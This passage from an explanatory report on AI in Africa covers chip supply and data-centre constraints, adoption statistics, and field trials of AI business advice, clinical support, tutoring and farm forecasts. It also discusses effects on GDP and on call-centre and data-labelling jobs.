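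Access to chips has so far depended more on money than on US permission to buy them. In January 2025 the US government announced limits that would have allowed most countries to buy about 50,000 advanced GPUs each over three years, but it withdrew them that May. Even under those limits, a single African country could have bought more chips than Cassava hopes to install across the continent by 2030.

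Nearly all the AI projects in Africa rely on Nvidia, which is a risk. A board investigation at the company in November drew attention to this dependence, according to *Nvidia Investigation Highlights How Much Africa's AI Build-Out Depends on One Supplier* (Whitehead, 2026). Data centres elsewhere also depend heavily on Nvidia, but an African buyer of 2,000 chips has much less influence over the company than Microsoft or Google does. If chips became scarce again, small customers would probably wait longest.

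### Which constraint would remain

The main obstacle depends on the data centre's size and users. A site of a few megawatts that serves local researchers and companies can usually find enough power, as Cassava did in Cape Town. Cassava's machines are now fully used, so its next obstacle is finance. If investors gave it the $1 billion, it would need customers for perhaps 25,000 more chips, and demand would probably become the main obstacle.

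A company such as Microsoft already has the money for a cloud campus of 100 MW or more and can get the chips. The first constraint is power, at least in a country with a grid as small as Kenya's. Even if Kenya had power to spare, a large campus could end up half empty, because the whole of East Africa might not have enough customers unless governments let data cross their borders more easily.

A data centre that sells computing abroad doesn't need local customers. Developers can train AI models far from their users, so they can choose sites based on electricity, construction costs and political stability. African sites would compete with the Gulf, Scandinavia and Texas, and expensive capital would hurt them more because customers could easily go elsewhere. Morocco may have the best chance, since it is close to Europe and has good conditions for solar and wind power. If the site near Casablanca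 is built and sells mainly to European customers, it will show that an African country can attract AI investment before its own demand is large.

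## Whether using AI raises output and incomes in Africa

African countries can gain from AI without hosting it if the people who use it produce and earn more. The African Development Bank, in its $1 trillion estimate, and the World Bank, in its advice to adopt existing tools first, both assume that they will. Few Africans use AI so far, and in field trials it has helped pupils learn but hasn't measurably improved patients' health or the average small firm's profits.

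### How many Africans use AI

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives the broadest estimates of AI use, measured as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot, during the quarter. Microsoft bases these estimates on anonymised activity on its own software and adjusts for other devices and operating systems, internet access and population. The table combines Microsoft's world figures with the African figures that TechCentral and Reframed's *South Africa’s AI adoption is outpacing the continent* took from the same data.

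| Place | Share of working-age people using generative AI, early 2026 |
|---|---|
| Global North | 27.5% |
| South Africa | 23.1% |
| World | 17.8% |
| Global South | 15.4% |
| Namibia, Botswana | About 15% |
| Egypt | 14.8% |
| Nigeria, Ghana | 10.1% |
| Kenya | 8.7% |
| Uganda, Tanzania, Ethiopia | Below 8% |

In the second quarter of 2026, the shares of working-age people using AI rose to 28.8% in the North and 16.2% in the South, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Microsoft describes a widening gap, and the difference did grow from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6. But the ratio hardly changed, with people in the North 1.78 times as likely to use AI as people in the South, compared with 1.75 times before.

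The figures for the poorest countries are the least reliable. When Microsoft has too little data on a country, it uses the regional average, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that this is why several countries in sub-Saharan Africa have identical values. Microsoft also collects data mainly from computers and has to estimate use on other devices, while most Africans go online by phone.

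Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%*, reports a much higher figure from a survey in which 97.5% of online adults in Kenya said they had used an AI tool in the past month, the highest rate in the world. The survey left out people who are offline, but that explains only part of the difference. If 40% of Kenyan adults are online, 97.5% of them would still be 39% of all adults, more than four times Microsoft's figure of 8.7%. Online surveys also tend to attract keen internet users, and Microsoft may miss people who use AI inside phone apps. The true share is probably well above 8.7% and well below 39%.

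Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, has a usage index that divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means average use. In September 2025 Anthropic put Nigeria at 0.2 and Singapore at 4.6. The index leaves out ChatGPT and every other rival, so it may understate AI use in countries where Claude is little known.

None of these measures shows whether anyone produced more. In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) classed about 35% of weekday Claude conversations as personal, and nearly half of weekend ones. Microsoft counts someone who asks for a recipe once a month as a user, the same as an accountant who works with AI all day.

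### Electricity, income and language

Access explains much of the gap between North and South. In the South, 88.9% of people have electricity and 65.7% use the internet, compared with 98.1% and 90.1% in the North. Dividing AI use by internet use gives a rough rate among people who are online:

North: 27.5% ÷ 90.1% = 31%

South: 15.4% ÷ 65.7% = 23%

Among people who are online, those in the North are therefore only 1.3 times as likely to use AI. This result partly reflects Microsoft's method, which uses internet access to calculate its estimates. But people do need a connection to use a chatbot, and only 38% of people in Africa are online, a smaller share than in the South as a whole.

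AI use also tends to rise with income. Anthropic found that 1% higher GDP per person goes with 0.7% more Claude use per person. If that held across the whole range, a country ten times as rich as another would use Claude about five times as much per person (10⁰·⁷ ≈ 5). Richer countries also have better internet and more office work, so extra income alone might not raise use by that much. Botswana is about as rich per person as South Africa, yet a much smaller share of its people use AI.

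Better language support seems to help where people already have good internet access. AI use in South Korea rose by 43% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, which Microsoft partly credits to models that handle Korean better. But South Korea has nearly universal internet access. Many Hausa speakers are offline and couldn't use an AI model even if it handled Hausa perfectly.

### Business advice in Kenya

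The best evidence on incomes comes from a trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya from May to November 2023. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* says that the owners worked in trades such as food, farming and car washing, and that 80% had never used generative AI. Researchers gave half of them an adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4, which they could message on WhatsApp. The other half received standard training guides from the International Labour Organization, according to D3, a research institute at Harvard. The researchers repeatedly asked both groups about their profits and revenues.

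*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports that the adviser made no detectable difference on average. But owners whose businesses were already doing well improved by about 15%, while those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse. The two effects differed by 0.27 standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary between participants.

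The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, so the difference probably came from which suggestions they followed. Struggling owners more often chose generic ones, such as cutting prices. Suppose a car wash charges $2 and spends $1.20 on each car. If the owner cuts the price to $1.80, the profit per car falls from 80 cents to 60 cents, and the business needs a third more customers to earn what it did before. An experienced owner is more likely to see that and ignore the suggestion.

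The trial could also have missed a small average gain. Profits vary so much between small businesses that a single comparison of two groups of 320 can reliably detect only effects of about 0.22 standard deviations or more. Repeated surveys can detect smaller effects, but not small enough to rule out a modest benefit. A text-message adviser costs so little that even a modest benefit could justify it.

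GPT-4 is also very old by today's standards. Newer models could prompt owners for their shop's costs before recommending a price cut, and might do less harm to weaker owners. Researchers would have to repeat the trial to find out, because the owners' judgement seems to have mattered at least as much as the quality of the advice.

### Support for clinicians in Kenya and Nigeria

Penda Health runs a chain of clinics in Nairobi, where clinical officers, who have less training than doctors, treat most patients. Penda built AI Consult, a tool that checks their notes during a visit and warns them of possible mistakes. An early version in 2024 required clinicians to click a button, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda then made the checks automatic.

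*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), the first large study of the new version, covered nearly 40,000 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Penda carried out the study with OpenAI, which supplied the model, and doctors judged errors from written notes. The improvement depended on managers encouraging clinicians to respond to the warnings.

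A later trial tested whether patients did better when clinical officers used the AI. It ran from April to July 2025 at 16 clinics, and the tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026). The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the AI and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, which Nature Medicine published in June 2026, reports that treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it.

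After adjustment for differences between the groups, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI. But the uncertainty range runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial doesn't show that AI helped. Even if AI does lower the odds by 23%, it would prevent only about five failures per 1,000 patients, because so few treatments fail.

The tool did improve clinicians' decisions and was safe, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. ReachMD reports lower spending on antibiotics. Fourteen days is also too short to detect some benefits. One Penda clinician told Michigan Public that the tool had led her to refer a child whose condition she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Early treatment could greatly benefit that child years later without changing a 14-day result.

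Evidence from Nigeria suggests that studies relying on written notes may overstate the benefits of AI in healthcare. Sautmann and Schwartz (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, describe a test at two outpatient clinics, where health workers drafted a treatment plan and could revise it after AI feedback. Doctors who later read the notes preferred the revised plans, but doctors who examined the same patients at the clinics saw little or no improvement. AI can make a record more complete and its reasoning clearer without making the diagnosis more accurate, and a reviewer who sees only the record can't easily tell whether the diagnosis improved.

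### Tutoring in Nigeria and Ghana

Results in schools are better. In June and July 2024, World Bank researchers ran a six-week English programme for about 800 secondary pupils in Benin City, Nigeria. The pupils used Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, in after-school sessions with teachers present. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations more than those of pupils outside the programme, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Pupils who were already doing well gained most, as in the business trial, but weaker pupils also improved.

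In Ghana, Owen Henkel and colleagues (2024) tested Rori, the mathematics tutor that works by text message, with about 1,000 pupils in 11 schools. Pupils who used it for half an hour twice a week over eight months improved their scores by 0.37 standard deviations more than pupils in the comparison schools. With only 11 schools, one or two unusually good head teachers could have influenced the result.

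In both trials, the pupils who used AI also got extra study time, while the others had only their normal lessons. Any well-run extra class would probably have produced some of the gain. A fairer test would give the comparison group the same extra hours with a textbook or a human tutor. But for a school that can't afford more teaching, a cheap way to make extra hours productive is valuable even if AI caused only part of the gain.

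The teachers and the lesson design probably matter a lot. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary pupils in Turkey, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that pupils with free access to GPT-4 did better in practice but scored 17% lower than their classmates on a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. A ministry that only handed out chatbot accounts might therefore get none of the gains measured in Benin City.

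### Advice and forecasts for farmers

Most evidence on digital advice for African farmers predates generative AI. In 2019 Raissa Fabregas, Michael Kremer and Frank Schilbach combined studies of farming advice delivered by mobile phone in sub-Saharan Africa and India. They found that it raised yields by 4% on average and increased the odds that farmers used recommended inputs, such as fertiliser, by 22%. AI might raise yields by more than 4% because it could give more specific advice, for example by answering questions about a diseased plant in the farmer's own language, though text messages already provide part of the benefit.

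Weather forecasting is among the most promising uses. AI models can produce a ten-day forecast within minutes on a single machine, while conventional methods need a supercomputer. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent AI forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers. An earlier trial in 250 villages in Telangana, India, tested how farmers respond to long-range monsoon forecasts, though not from the newest AI models. Farmers planted less land when the forecast was worse than they had expected, and spent more on seed and fertiliser when it was better.

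There is less evidence for African farmers. African rains follow different patterns from the Indian monsoon, and forecasters there have fewer observations to check and correct their models. According to the World Meteorological Organization, Africa has 37 weather radars, compared with 345 in Europe. Farmers who trust a wrong forecast can lose their seed, so an African forecasting service needs testing in each region before it advises millions of people.

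### From trial results to national growth

A trial measures the effect on people who received a tool, often with help from a research team. The effect on GDP also depends on how widely the tool spreads and how large the sector is. With farming at about a sixth of African GDP, advice that raised every farm's output by 4% would raise GDP by:

4% × 1/6 = about 0.7%

Better schooling takes longer to raise incomes. Around 12 million Africans join a workforce of more than 500 million each year, or a little over 2% of the total. If AI tutoring reached all of them at school and raised their later earnings by a hypothetical 5%, total labour income would rise by about 0.1% a year, or a little over 1% after a decade. These gains are worthwhile for cheap tools, but far smaller than the 24% rise in GDP behind the $1 trillion estimate, which would also need large gains in offices, factories and shops.

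Some gains in a trial come at the expense of people outside it. If an AI adviser helps one car wash attract customers from another on the same street, the first owner's profit rises and the second's falls. The country gains only if the business also becomes more efficient or attracts people who weren't already using a car wash. Farmers' gains can also shrink when all of them harvest more, because local prices may drop and much of the benefit then goes to people who buy food.

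Programmes often get worse as they grow. In Kenya, Tessa Bold and colleagues compared two versions of a scheme that gave schools an extra teacher on a short contract. Test scores rose where a charity ran the scheme, but not where the government did. An AI tool is easier to copy than a good teacher, since the software is the same everywhere. But the coaching that persuaded Penda's clinicians to act on the tool's warnings is harder to copy than the software, and most public clinics have neither Penda's managers nor its digital patient records.

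Correct advice can also be useless to people who lack the means to act on it. Farmers in sub-Saharan Africa use around 20 kilograms of fertiliser per hectare, a small fraction of the world average, often because they can't afford more. An app that accurately diagnoses poor soil won't raise the yield of a farmer who can't buy what the soil needs. Similarly, a clinician needs medicine to treat a correctly diagnosed illness, and a tailor with a good business plan needs power for the sewing machine. A trial in a well-supplied clinic will therefore overstate how much an AI tool can help in a poorly supplied one.

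*Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) estimates the economic value of current AI use. It estimates the working time saved in each of a sample of Claude conversations, scales the total up to cover other AI services, and values it at local wages. The time saved is worth 4.2% of GDP in high-income countries, about 0.6% in middle-income countries and 0.1% in low-income countries.

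In poor countries, nearly all of this value goes to a small group of professionals. Fan and Nguyen measure this with an index that is 0 when each occupation's share of AI's benefits matches its share of employment, and close to 1 when the best-paid occupations get almost all the benefits. The United States scores 0.49, Kenya 0.78 and Tanzania 0.98. Fewer than 5% of Tanzanian workers are in professional jobs. These scores may exaggerate the difference between countries, because Anthropic withholds data on tasks that appear only a few times in a country. In countries with few Claude users, this removes the less common uses and makes the benefits look more concentrated than they are.

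The dollar estimates are also uncertain. Claude itself estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and Fan and Nguyen's total for all the countries they studied ranges from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion a year, depending on how they scale it up. Saving time also may not raise output. If a lawyer in Kampala drafts a contract in one hour instead of three, Uganda's GDP rises only if the other two hours go into more paid work. Fan and Nguyen cite a survey in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia in which most firms reported no measurable effect of AI on productivity so far. African firms use AI less, so they are unlikely to have seen larger gains.

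Better models should raise these gains, but probably sooner for programmers, accountants and other office workers than for people on farms and in small shops, where more of the work is physical.

### Lost work in call centres and data labelling

AI could also reduce the incomes of Africans who never use it. Foreign companies pay workers in Kenya, South Africa, Rwanda and elsewhere to answer customers' calls and label AI training data. AI can now do most of the tasks in both kinds of work.

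In an American study that Fan and Nguyen cite, an AI assistant raised call-centre workers' productivity by 15%, and the least experienced improved most. This helps the workers who stay, but if the number of calls doesn't change, a company needs only 87% as many of them (1 ÷ 1.15). Software that handles calls by itself could remove many more jobs. In 2025 the consultancies Caribou and Genesis Analytics estimated that AI could automate 40% of the tasks in Africa's outsourcing industry by 2030. That projection covers tasks rather than jobs, and companies may respond by giving workers other duties.

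Low wages give Kenyan call-centre workers some protection, because a company gains less from automating their work than from automating the same work in Britain. By Fan and Nguyen's figures, AI saves about 0.29 hours on a typical customer question, which is worth around $4.60 to an employer who pays $16 an hour in Britain but only 58 cents to one who pays $2 an hour in Nairobi. The protection disappears once an AI system can handle the whole call for less than 58 cents.

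Data labelling was never well paid. TIME magazine reported in January 2023 that Kenyan workers who labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. OpenAI paid their employer, Sama, $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also covered its other costs. The workers received 11% to 16% of what OpenAI paid.

Even this work is insecure. In March 2024 Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, abruptly stopped offering work in Kenya and several other countries. The company's decision to leave doesn't show that AI had replaced the workers, but there was already evidence that it could replace some of them. In 2023 Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues found that ChatGPT labelled short texts more accurately than online workers did, at about a thirtieth of the cost. AI developers still need people for harder judgements, but they increasingly want doctors,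 lawyers and programmers, and need fewer people for simple tasks such as drawing boxes around cars in images.

There is no reliable count of African jobs lost to AI in either industry. Even if every job in both industries disappeared, only a tiny share of the continent's workforce would be affected. But these are formal jobs with regular pay, which many young graduates can't find elsewhere, and they bring in foreign currency. A country could lose this export income within a few years, well before it sees the benefits of better tutoring, which take a generation to arrive.

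### Whether the gains needed local computing

Supporters of using AI and supporters of owning it disagree about whether Africa needs its own data centres to benefit. The main African trials relied on foreign suppliers or services for the AI or its delivery.

| Tool | AI and delivery | What had to be in Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Business adviser, Kenya | OpenAI's GPT-4, through WhatsApp | Phones and internet access |
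| AI Consult, Kenya | OpenAI's GPT-4o, inside Penda's software | Digital patient records, programmers, trained clinicians |
| English tutoring, Nigeria | Microsoft Copilot | School computers, power, teachers |
| Rori, Ghana | An AI tutor, through WhatsApp | Phones and supervised study time |

The pupils' gains in Nigeria and Ghana therefore didn't require an African-owned data centre. More local compute wouldn't obviously have improved the disappointing results either. Even with a server in Nairobi, struggling shopkeepers would still have had to work out which advice to ignore, and two weeks would still have been too short to see the benefit of an early referral.

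Renting is also much cheaper at this scale. Suppose a group of clinics has 400,000 visits a year and pays a foreign supplier 5 cents per visit for AI checks. The yearly bill is $20,000, half the price of one advanced GPU. Buying chips would make sense only if many clinics shared them, or if the law required patients' records to stay in the country.

In both cases, local skills mattered much more than local chips. Penda's staff designed the tool around their own clinics and changed it when clinicians ignored the first version. A school network that works in West Africa built Rori. These cases support the part of the ownership argument about African developers.

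The trials do not test the other reasons for owning computing, because they were short, their suppliers kept the service running, and most participants could work in English. A supplier can retire any model it hosts. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, although software developers could still use it at the time. If a clinic's model were retired, the clinic would have to test the replacement before trusting it with patients. It could avoid this by using a downloaded model.

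A trial comparing the same tool on a foreign model and on an African-hosted one would be more informative. Researchers could measure cost, interruptions, accuracy in languages such as Hausa or Amharic, and how willing patients are to share their data. If the local version did no better, governments would have a weaker economic case for building more computing capacity, though they might still want some as insurance.
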